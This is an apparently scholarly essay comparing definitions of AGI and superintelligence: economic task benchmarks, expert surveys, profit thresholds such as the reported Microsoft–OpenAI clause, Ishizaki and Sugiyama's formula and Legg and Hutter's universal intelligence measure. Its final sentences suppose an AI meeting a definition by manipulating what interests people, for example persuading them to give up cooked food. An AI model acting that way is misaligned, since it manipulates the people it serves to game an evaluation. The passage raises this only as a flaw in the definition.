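Neither test includes manual work, working in a team or talking to a client. Both also provide the information the worker needs, whereas people at work often have to find out what the problem is. When OpenAI cut its requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. An AI could score 100% on both tests and still fail a definition that requires surpassing humans at all valuable tasks. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this about their own index.

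Mazeika and colleagues are more optimistic about work that doesn't exist yet. They argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" (without just learning the quirks of the test) would probably have the general skills to automate new jobs too. This is a version of the reply to Togelius in the previous section. It has the same weakness, which is that a list of old projects doesn't measure how fast an AI learns a new one.

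The condition about overfitting also matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real use because test questions leak into training data. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private for this reason. OpenAI published all 220 tasks behind its main scores, so a later model could score well partly because its developer had trained it on them.

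### What the expert surveys ask

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will reach certain milestones, so it can't give them a list of tasks. Its 2023 survey, described by Katja Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labour as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

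For both milestones, the survey asks researchers to ignore aspects of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and gives being accepted onto a jury as an example. The exemption covers only aspects of a task, so a machine still has to weigh evidence better than a juror does, but it needn't satisfy a law that says jurors must be human. Each respondent has to decide how far the exemption extends, so two respondents may be forecasting different events.

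The survey also tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and gives no reference year. "Every task" most naturally means every task people do when the milestone arrives, which is the current-date reading. A researcher who expects people to find new work would then give a later date than one who considers only today's jobs, even if they agreed completely about the technology.

The medians given earlier, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation, come from this 2023 survey. Aguilera Briones adds that the forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027. According to Sarma and colleagues, the previous year's survey had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, so the first date moved 13 years closer and the second 48. They also report that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The two milestones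 are 69 years apart, so wording effects of this size can't explain the whole gap.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it requires machines to be in use as well as capable. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. A more likely explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of everything a job involves, including parts that no list of tasks mentions, though the survey can't confirm this.

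Surveys have defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts uses "every" instead of "most", and also requires machines to be better and cheaper than humans. Sarma and colleagues give both definitions under the same name, but the dates from the two surveys are for different achievements.

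A forecast that uses the words "more cheaply" depends on future wages. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses a similar standard, requiring AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". It notes that twenty years of economic growth could make $25 an hour, in today's money, a much more common price for human labour. Suppose a machine does a job as well as a person for $25 an hour, the person earns $20, and wages grow by 2% a year. The machine fails the cost condition now but meets it after about 11 years, even if its performance and running cost stay the same.

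Some forecasters leave out manual work but set a higher standard for the rest. Sarma and colleagues describe "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, requires AI to automate the "vast majority" of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

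A forecast can also omit tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040, with the median expert comparing it to a "technology of the century". That forecast does not specify which tasks AI will do better than people.

### Ninety per cent of the roles of 2025

A few definitions include the year in their wording. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold, supposedly common in forecasting and risk research, of automating more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. As in the AI Impacts surveys, automation has to be feasible but need not have been adopted.

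The origin of this threshold is unclear. Aguilera Briones cites the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues as the example of such thresholds in forecasting. But Sarma and colleagues define AGI by "most economically valuable work", and none of the eight definitions in their terminology chapter includes 90% or the year 2025. The threshold may come from another source or be Aguilera Briones's own summary of how forecasters talk.

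Whatever its source, it is a clear example of the fixed-date reading. The 10% allowance also keeps a few roles reserved for humans, such as juror or priest, from blocking the result.

What counts as a role is less clear. The US wage data that OpenAI used for its benchmark cover 831 occupations. If each is one role, an AI must be able to do 748 of them and can fail at the other 83. Those 83 could include nursing, teaching and building work, which employ far more people than most occupations. An AI might therefore pass while well over 10% of workers did jobs it couldn't do. Counting workers instead of occupations would avoid this but would give rare, difficult jobs almost no weight.

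Aguilera Briones also doubts that anyone could tell whether an AI can do a task without deploying it. A company may claim that its AI could run a hospital ward, but no one would know until hospitals let it try. The 90% threshold is for AGI or large economic effects. Superintelligence in the sense of "all" would also require the last 10% of tasks, which may include those at which people are furthest ahead.

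### Criteria that count money instead of tasks

Some criteria don't use a list of tasks. METR's briefing mentions two that measure economic effects: $100 billion in profits, and growth of 10% a year in world GDP, which a 2025 news report attributes to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman used a company worth $1 billion as the criterion when he asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang thought AI had already achieved this, but added: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever."

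Huang's remark illustrates the dating problem. A company's market value can halve in a week because interest rates rise or investors change their minds. If AGI means AI that can build a company worth $1 billion, a system could qualify because of one good week on the stock market. Fortune points out that the test is also narrower than most definitions of AGI, because a successful business may not need the full range of human cognitive skills.

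The profit threshold has mattered more in practice because it reportedly came from a contract. According to press reports in December 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan connect this to a condition that Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI OpenAI developed. The definition therefore affected how long Microsoft could profit from its investment.

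Profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as ability. Suppose an AI has a billion subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and costs $140 billion a year to run. It earns $240 billion a year, of which $100 billion is profit. Then a rival releases an equally good AI, and competition forces the price down to $12. Revenue falls to $144 billion and profit to $4 billion. The first AI is as capable as before, and the world now has two such systems, but neither is near the threshold. An AI that its developer gave away would never reach the threshold, even if it were very capable.

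A mediocre AI might eventually reach the profit threshold. Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for AGI to "generate" the profit, and whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value. If a product's income minus its costs is enough, they argue, the threshold only sets a length of time. Based on revenues from Microsoft's Copilot, they estimate perhaps ten years. On that reading, an AI could become AGI by staying on sale. This is worse than the instability Togelius complained of, because it doesn't require any change in the economy.

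Fletcher and Khan think the threshold may also reward the companies for postponing a declaration of AGI, or for being vague about what their systems can do, even when the technology is the same. A company that controls its own prices and investment has some control over when it makes a profit, and could delay one by spending more on new data centres, but it can't change the list of jobs in the US economy so easily.

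The reported figure is a poor guide to the current agreement, because Microsoft published statements about new stages of the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026, Fletcher and Khan wrote that independent experts have to verify a declaration of AGI under the partnership. This is an improvement on a profit target, since experts can examine what a system does and ignore what it earns. It also means that someone other than OpenAI certifies the result, which the Charter does not provide for. But if the experts use the Charter's definition, they still have to choose which year's work counts, whether to measure it in tasks, jobs or dollars, and which humans the AI has to outperform.

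## Defining superintelligence by scientifically analysable tasks

Lists of occupations, sets of freelance projects and profit targets go out of date because they are based on what people pay for. An alternative is to define superintelligence by every human task that science can analyse, whether or not anyone would pay for it. An AI is then superintelligent if it surpasses humans at every task whose performance independent observers can specify, score and check.

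Nobody seems to have published the proposal in those words. The closest is a formula by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, two researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, in *The Age of Superintelligence* (2024). Most of their paper speculates about how superintelligence would affect work, class and art, and the formula defines the term. They remark that cognitive tests may generate "the metric called intelligence", which suggests some sympathy with defining intelligence by whatever tests can measure. But they don't restrict the tests to what science can analyse, and in a companion paper, *Large Language Models* (2024), they describe AGI with the familiar phrase "virtually all domains of interest". Only the formula is theirs, and the restriction to scientifically analysable tasks, with the conditions that spell it out, is a reconstruction of what the proposal needs to work.

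### Ishizaki and Sugiyama's formula

Write Γ (the Greek capital gamma) for a cognitive test, Γ(*M*) for the score of an AI model *M* on that test, and Γ(*H*) for the human score. Superintelligence exists when

∀Γ : ∃*M* : Γ(*M*) ≥ Γ(*H*)

In words, for every cognitive test there is a model that scores at least as high as humans.

An AI therefore only has to match the human score to count as superintelligent. Ishizaki and Sugiyama write in the text that the model's score "exceeds" the human one, so the "≥" may be a slip, but it makes a large difference. They also don't specify which humans set Γ(*H*). If it is the average adult's score, an AI that was exactly average at everything would be superintelligent, though most people would call that AGI. Good's definition and *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* both require an AI to exceed the human level.

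However, the definition should arguably allow ties, because adults already score 100% on some tests, such as counting to ten. No machine can beat 100%, so requiring AI to outscore humans on every test would make superintelligence impossible. The formula for the economic definition, *A*(*t*) > *H*(*t*), has the same fault for any paid task that people already do perfectly. It would be better to require AI to do at least as well as humans on every task, and better on those that humans do imperfectly.

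The formula also allows a different model to pass each test. Suppose there were only three tests and three models:

| Test | Humans | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Translation | 50 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Recalling digits | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

For each test, some model at least equals humans, so the formula holds even though no model passes more than one test. Swapping the first two parts, to give ∃*M* : ∀Γ, would require a single model to pass every test. Ishizaki and Sugiyama decline to do this because they don't think a single all-purpose intelligence has to exist. *AI as IA* points out that Bostrom has a separate term, "domain-specific" superintelligence, for a system like Model A that vastly surpasses humans in one domain and is useless outside it. Under the formula, enough of these systems together count as superintelligence proper.

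Researchers debated the same problem with an older definition. In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "Psychometric AI", which counts an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) traces the idea of giving AI such tests to a 1964 program that solved parts of them. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter objected that an agent could meet this definition with just a collection of specialised algorithms, such as one for finding patterns in shapes and another for continuing number sequences. Such a collection might satisfy an employer, since a firm can buy several programs, but it has no way to choose the right program for a problem or to handle a problem that none of them fits.

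### Counting models that do not exist yet

Ishizaki and Sugiyama partly meet this objection with another clause. An AI also surpasses humans on a test if it can produce a suitable *M* in finite time by programming and other engineering. When new jobs appear, an AI that builds a better-than-human model for the new work can therefore still count as superintelligent.

"Finite" sets no deadline. A short program can write out every possible program in order of length, run each one for a little longer in every round, and try each one on the test. If a computer can score the test and some program can pass it, this search will eventually find a program that passes. Suppose the shortest such program is 1,000 bits long, which is less than a full text message. The search might have to go through about 10^301 candidates, which would take far longer than the age of the universe but still a finite time.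 A competent student could write the search program in an afternoon, and for tests of this kind it would meet the definition of superintelligence. Ishizaki and Sugiyama presumably have practical engineering in mind, so the clause needs a time limit and a budget.

They also move rather quickly between superiority on one test and superiority on every test. They connect the clause with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep designing better ones, and say it starts when an AI can create an AI superior to itself in "some" cognitive test. But the formula covers every test. A program that adjusts its own settings and gets slightly better at reading handwriting has surpassed itself on one test, and it may still be useless at law or chemistry. In their companion paper, the condition for self-improvement is that the most complex program a language model can write is more complex than the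 code needed to train a successor. Meeting that condition would be a remarkable feat of programming, but it would not supply a robot hand or patient records for a rare disease, which some tests might require.

Good also connected superintelligence with building machines, but he inferred the ability to build from superiority at everything, while Ishizaki and Sugiyama use that ability as a proxy for superiority. In the passage that Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010), designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone, so it could design even better machines. Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, which are separable in practice. A bright medical student, for example, may become a surgeon in ten years but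 isn't yet competent to operate. It seems clearer to count what an AI can do now, and to state separately what it could learn or build within, say, a year.

Building can't count for the humans as well, or, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they could match any superintelligence by first building one.

### A test that only humans can pass

The formula is too broad because it covers "any cognitive test". This includes a test that gives one point to anyone who is human and none to anyone else. No AI can match the human score on that test, so under the formula superintelligence is impossible, however able AI becomes.

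Ishizaki and Sugiyama discuss a similar case, Usain Bolt's 100 metres in 9.58 seconds. Countless machines can cover the distance in less time, but nobody admires a car for doing it in 9 seconds, because people assume that the runner has to use a human body. Ishizaki and Sugiyama reply that a superintelligence could create a human clone who ran it in 9.5 seconds.

The clone would also earn the point on the human-only test, but a person would have passed it, and the AI would only have supplied that person. An AI that hired Bolt could claim his sprint time with nearly as much justification. The examiner can also change the rule to give the point only to people whom no machine created, and then the clone fails too.

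Limiting the difficulty of the tests doesn't help. One definition listed by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues counts an agent as fully general if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, measured by the resources they need. But being human takes no resources, so the human-only test is among the easiest. The problem with that test is that the score depends on the test-taker's identity.

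### When a task is scientifically analysable

A definition that covers every test therefore has to restrict what counts as one. Three conditions seem to be enough. A task is scientifically analysable if:

- it has a specified goal, so that people know before anyone attempts it what would count as doing it well;
- other people can reproduce the score;
- the score depends on the output and not on who produced it.

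A task must have a goal, because otherwise performance on it can't be scored. "Tidy the garden" is not yet a task in this sense, because one gardener may cut the grass while another pulls up weeds, and nobody can tell which of them did better. The goal can be complex, such as a client's detailed brief. Requiring a goal also fits Ishizaki and Sugiyama's own view of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with a given amount of resources.

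The requirement that others can reproduce the score comes from ordinary scientific practice. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) applies the methods psychologists use for mental tests, and suggests giving an AI the same test several times to see how stable its performance is. For an analysable task, the score must also measure success at the stated goal. Anybody can count the words in an essay and get the same number, but that number doesn't measure how good the essay is. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Scores on a valid test of critical thinking, for example, should agree more closely with scores on tests of argumentation than with scores on tests of spatial reasoning.

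The last condition excludes the human-only test, because an examiner who sees only the output can't award the point. Evaluators can often check this condition with a blind test like the one with two unlabelled recordings. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) also wants tests for both humans and machines to avoid knowledge that only humans acquire and irrelevant machine advantages, such as fast reactions. These restrictions are sensible for isolating intelligence, but a definition that requires AI to win at everything doesn't need them. A test of reaction time does no harm because the AI passes it, and a test that relies on human experience, such as guessing which of two chairs will hurt your back after an hour, may reveal something that the AI can't do.

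A small change of wording can move a task in or out of the set. "A human runs 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds" fails the last condition. If "a human" is replaced with "something with two legs", the task satisfies all three conditions, and a robot could attempt it. "Something travels 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds" also satisfies all three, and a car can do it easily.

A task is scientifically analysable if observers can measure how well someone does it, even if they can't explain how the person does it. For example, even without a theory of humour, they can count how often a particular audience laughs at unlabelled jokes.

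The recent work most similar to the proposal is *A Definition of AGI*, which specifies well-scoped tasks that anyone can assess by hand and leaves out "specialized economically valuable know-how". But it covers only what educated individuals can commonly do, while the proposal covers anything that any human can do and others can score.

### Four tasks compared

The two task sets overlap, but neither contains the other. In this comparison, "valuable" means that somebody pays for the task.

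| Task | Economically valuable? | Scientifically analysable? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a tax return | Yes | Yes |
| Making a painting that a collector buys for its signature | Yes | No |
| Recalling a string of digits | No | Yes |
| Private prayer | No | No |

A tax return has a clear goal, which is to report what the law requires. Two accountants who check the same papers should usually arrive at the same figure, and the tax owed doesn't depend on whether a human did the calculation. Much paid work is like this, so an AI that met either the economic or the scientific definition would have to be able to do much of the same work.

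A collector who pays millions for a Picasso wants a picture that Picasso painted. An exact copy would sell for a tiny fraction of the price, even if nobody could see a difference. Ishizaki and Sugiyama use the critic Walter Benjamin's term "aura" for the uniqueness that an artwork has because it exists only in one place at one time, and that it loses through copying. Because the price depends on who painted the picture, producing a genuine Picasso is not a scientifically analysable task. Painting a picture that experts can't tell from a Picasso is a different task, which is analysable.

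The same condition removes the live human violinist and the human juror from the set, so they need no special exemption. But it has the same drawback as an exemption. Observers can score whether a nurse gives the correct dose, but the definition doesn't count any comfort that comes from knowing the nurse is human. An economic definition would therefore still be better for forecasting wages.

In a digit-recall test, an examiner reads out digits at a steady pace and the person repeats them. The score is the length of the longest string repeated correctly. Psychologists use these tests to measure short-term memory, but hardly anyone earns a living by passing them. The task is easy for computers, so including it barely raises the standard for superintelligence. Other unpaid tasks raise it more. The definition again covers proofs that nobody would buy, as Good's did, and it also covers finding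 the way through an unfamiliar town without a map.

An outside observer cannot tell whether a person's private prayer has succeeded, and if someone else says the prayer, it is no longer that person's. Observers could count the words or record a pulse, but neither is the goal of praying. Prayer would count as an economically valuable task only if "valuable" meant that people benefit from it.

Because this definition ignores whether anyone pays for a task, economic changes can't alter the set of tasks. If a country abolished income tax, its accountants would stop preparing returns, but observers could still score a return under the old rules. Observers could also have tested the repair of farm robots that break down in mud in 2029, before any were in use. They could have built a robot, put it in a wet field, and timed people and the AI as they repaired it. The AI would have failed then too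 because its hands were clumsy, so it would not have counted as superintelligent in 2029 and could not have lost that status in 2035.

### When science changes

The tasks that observers can score also change over time. In 1800, doctors could not confirm tuberculosis by finding the bacterium, because nobody knew it existed. Suppose that in 2030 an AI beats humans at every task observers can score, but in 2033 psychologists find a reliable way to measure how well someone consoles a bereaved person, and the AI turns out to be bad at it. If "analysable" means analysable with current methods, the AI stops being superintelligent in 2033 even though it has not changed. Togelius disliked the economic definition for the same reason.

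The best reply is that the AI was just as bad at consoling people in 2030, when nobody could measure it, so the psychologists discovered a weakness that already existed. A newly valuable job, by contrast, had no economic value before someone wanted it done. No discovery could have shown that repairing farm robots was valuable before anyone wanted them repaired.

But this reply works only if the definition counts tasks that are analysable in principle, including those that need methods nobody has invented yet. The definition of psychometric AI avoided such speculation by counting only "established" tests, so its set of tests grows whenever psychologists establish a new one. Counting tasks analysable in principle keeps the set fixed, but any judgement that an AI is superintelligent is then provisional. "Human task" must also mean anything people could do, not just what they already do. Otherwise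 a definition written in 1800 would leave out programming.

### A set that nobody can list

A stable set of such tasks is too large and vague for anyone to write down. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions based on performance leave evaluators with "an ever-expanding and ill-defined set of benchmarks", and that a definition nobody can measure hardly counts as one. Aguilera Briones objects that people can enlarge or narrow the task set afterwards to get the verdict they want. He adds that definitions of this type have never required a system to face a task its designers did not anticipate.

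One can answer part of this, because a definition needs a way to check membership, not a complete list. For example, anyone can work out that 91 isn't prime, because it is 7 × 13, even though nobody can list all the primes. Similarly, anyone can propose a task and others can check it against the three conditions, though they will sometimes disagree about how reproducible a score has to be.

As under the all-times reading, one clear failure disqualifies an AI, but success is much harder to show. Suppose evaluators draw 300 tasks at random and the AI passes every one. An AI that failed 1% of all tasks would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The evaluators could be fairly confident that the AI's failure rate was below 1%, but the definition requires success at every task, so even a very low failure rate is too high. They also can't draw tasks at random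 from a set that nobody can list, so in practice they would draw from someone's incomplete list.

It would be better to let critics choose the tasks after the developer has finished the AI. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a similar challenge proposed by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, in which programmers see the types of intelligence test in advance at one level but not at the other. Critics would look for weaknesses, so an AI that kept succeeding at their tasks for several years would have better evidence in its favour than any random sample could give. Letting critics choose would also meet Aguilera Briones's point about unanticipated tasks. A collection of special programs would do badly, because it would have no program for a new kind of test.

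### Trivial tasks

Memorising a nonsense rhyme and designing a vaccine both satisfy the three conditions. Suppose an AI could design vaccines, run a railway and prove new theorems, but was slightly worse than people at balancing a spoon on its nose. If the definition strictly covers every task, this AI would not be superintelligent. The economic definition mostly avoids this problem, because few people pay for spoon-balancing.

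Limiting the definition to cognitive tasks, in line with Ishizaki and Sugiyama's "cognitive test", would exclude the spoon example but keep plenty of odd puzzles and parlour games. The best defence of keeping them is that people usually manage them with general skills they already have. Few developers would train an AI on a newly invented game, so if people learn it in a minute and the AI doesn't, the AI probably lacks something that matters for other tasks too.

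This defence doesn't justify letting one strange task outweigh everything else. The obvious remedy is to require only "nearly all" tasks, but then evaluators have to count them, and the count depends on how they divide them up. There are about 8 × 10^23 ordered pairs of twelve-digit numbers. If multiplying each pair is a separate task, a simple calculator program can do more tasks than anyone will ever name, and might even do "most" of a list that included them all. Treating multiplication as one task prevents this, but another evaluator could divide up medicine or poetry just as arbitrarily. So a version of the definition that allows some failures needs weights for the tasks, and this proposal no longer includes the rough weights that prices supplied.

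### Moral and artistic judgement

The most serious omission is probably moral and artistic judgement. People can't always agree on which of two poems is better or whether a lie was justified, and they can't settle it by measurement. The definition excludes tasks whose scores nobody can reproduce, so an AI could count as superintelligent while giving terrible moral advice.

A task can still be scientifically analysable when individual judges disagree. Suppose one of two poems really is better by the stated standard, and each judge independently recognises it 82% of the time. Two judges will agree only about 70% of the time, which is close to the rate among OpenAI's expert graders. But if two separate panels of nine judges vote, their majorities will agree more than 97% of the time. A panel can give a reproducible score even when single judges can't. This fails if the judges differ in taste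 rather than accuracy. If half of all readers prefer each poem, two panels will agree only half the time, however large they are.

Parts of ethics and art remain in the set. Observers can test whether someone notices a contradiction in a moral argument, applies a written code of conduct correctly, or predicts which decisions a friend will regret. They can also check which of two unlabelled tunes a given audience prefers. Bringsjord and Schimanski included tests of artistic and literary creativity in Psychometric AI, so they evidently thought some aspects of art were measurable. The set excludes determining whether a moral verdict is right, or whether a work is good in some sense beyond what a specified audience thinks of it.

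The best reply to the objection is that including these questions wouldn't help. If nobody can determine who judges better, nobody can determine whether an AI surpasses humans at judging, or therefore whether it meets the definition. The economic definition has the same problem. It includes the work of judges and art critics because people pay for it, but evaluators still have to decide whether the AI does that work better. Scoring the AI by approval would be worse, because it could win approval by being persuasive instead of right.

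Ishizaki and Sugiyama don't see the omission of art as a loss. They think art is what will be left to humans once AI outperforms them at everything useful, because no AI could optimise art's intrinsic value. The omission of moral judgement is harder to accept. People may well ask a superintelligent AI for moral advice, and even if the AI passed every analysable test, that would not show that they should take its advice.

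## Definitions based on all computable tasks, human interest or learning

Counting every scientifically analysable task removes prices from the definition of superintelligence, but it doesn't settle how much weight each task should get. An older proposal, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), scores a system on every task that a computer could set and gives simpler tasks more weight.

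### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing buttons, and an environment is whatever responds to it. In each round the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so a description of the environment also describes the task.

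In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player has to learn this while playing and change the guess.

An agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is its score.
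- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *μ* is one of them.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

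Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so these tests already measure the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence.

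One could define superintelligence as scoring well above humans on this measure. The formula doesn't include wages, prices or dates. If a computer can simulate repairing a farm robot, that task was in *E* before farm robots existed.

### A calculation with three environments

Suppose *E* contained only three environments, the first two of which come from Legg and Hutter:

- **Alternation.** The agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its last one.
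- **Slide.** The agent earns a little for resting at the bottom of a playground slide and nothing for climbing, but earns more in the next round by sliding down. An agent that looks only one round ahead will choose to rest.
- **Chess.** The agent earns 1 for winning.

One agent is a program that can only play chess. The other is a simple learner that keeps track of which actions have led to rewards. The program lengths and rewards here are invented.

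| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1/64, or about 0.016. The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.4/8 = 0.25, 16 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic learner, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

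This measure weights tasks by simplicity instead of price. Nursing has a large weight under a price-based measure because people spend so much on it. But if a hospital ward takes 1,000 more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, this measure gives it about 10^301 times less weight. An AI could therefore outscore humans mainly by being good at toy problems.

Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. An algorithm that outscored people would count as superintelligent even if it couldn't do any human job.

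### Why nobody can compute the score

No method can calculate *K* for every environment. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer and closer to the true score but never finishes the calculation.

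Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

A practical test could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environments they describe, and weight the results by program length. Measuring complexity by running time as well as length would make it computable. The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, measures complexity this way for letter sequences. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (the answer is g) has a complexity of 12. People have taken the test with plausible results, but it only requires them to spot patterns, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure also covers tasks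 in which the agent's actions change what happens next.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on its language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another reference machine changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

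Suppose the new machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, alternation takes 6 and the slide takes 7. The chess program now scores 0.5, and the learner scores 0.8/64 + 0.4/128, or about 0.016. The chess program's score has gone from one sixteenth of the learner's to 32 times the learner's, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent systems. But with less natural machines, the results can be absurd. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the maximum score on some reference machine. Their proof gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the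 chosen strategy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They call the score "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped invent it.

Nobody has found a convincing rule for excluding such machines. One could require the reference machine to be easy to simulate on a standard computer, but then somebody would have to choose the standard computer. The choice of machine is arbitrary, but this is a less serious problem than the one Togelius raised about economic value, because once researchers agree on a machine, it doesn't change when the economy does.

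### Why some weighting is unavoidable

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Weighting every environment equally would avoid this dispute, but it doesn't work because there are infinitely many environments, and any equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

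Equal weights fail even for a finite set of tasks, because of the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that all search algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible problems of a given type. An algorithm that does better on one class of problems must therefore do worse on another, as they explain in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

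Prediction works in a similar way. Suppose a machine sees the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict whether the next one is 0 or 1. If all 16 four-digit sequences are equally likely, 1110 is as likely as 1111, so a machine that predicts 1 is right half the time, as is one that predicts 0 or tosses a coin. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this result depends on treating all sequences as equally likely. If simpler sequences are more likely, 1111 is more likely than 1110, and the machine that predicts 1 does better.

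If all tasks had equal weight, every AI would have the same average as humans, so none could be superintelligent. Nor could any AI meet a requirement to beat humans at every computable task. Leike and Hutter prove that no strategy can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two strategies ever lead to different results, each does better than the other in some environment.

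Legg and Hutter give an example in which a sensible player loses. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note, so after a few rounds a sensible player says yes every time. But the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the 13th note. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no and survive. Since there are computable environments like this for every strategy, an AI can surpass humans only on average across environments, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Scientifically analysable tasks may escape this problem if the examiner tells everyone the rules in advance.

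There is also a positive argument for favouring simple problems. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, suppose that an unknown computer program generated the problem. If coin tosses determine each bit of the program, short programs are more likely than long ones, which makes simple problems more likely. With these weights, some search methods do beat others, but not by much. Under weak assumptions, no computable method finds the best answer much faster than random search.

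*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the problems people really face are the ones that matter in practice. Price is a rough guide to which problems those are. Simplicity is a reasonable assumption for someone who knows nothing about the world, but people who want to know how AI will affect hospitals already know quite a lot about the world.

### Tasks of human interest

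Legg and Hutter also co-wrote Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and others. They use Legg and Hutter's score only as a theoretical guide, and acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of whether an AI is useful in ours. Their working definition of superintelligence is an AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain (the board game Go and protein structure prediction).

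Like Bostrom's "domains of interest", this set includes things that people care about but don't pay for, such as looking after a parent. It leaves out most of the toy problems that dominate Legg and Hutter's score, and it doesn't change when the price of food falls.

But human interest also changes. In 1850 nobody was trying to land an aeroplane or design a video game, and few people in rich countries now want to know how to harness oxen. The words "virtually all" allow for a few such changes, but not for as many as might follow very capable AI. An AI could even bring itself closer to qualifying by changing what interests people. If it was bad at cooking, for example, it could persuade people to give up cooked food.

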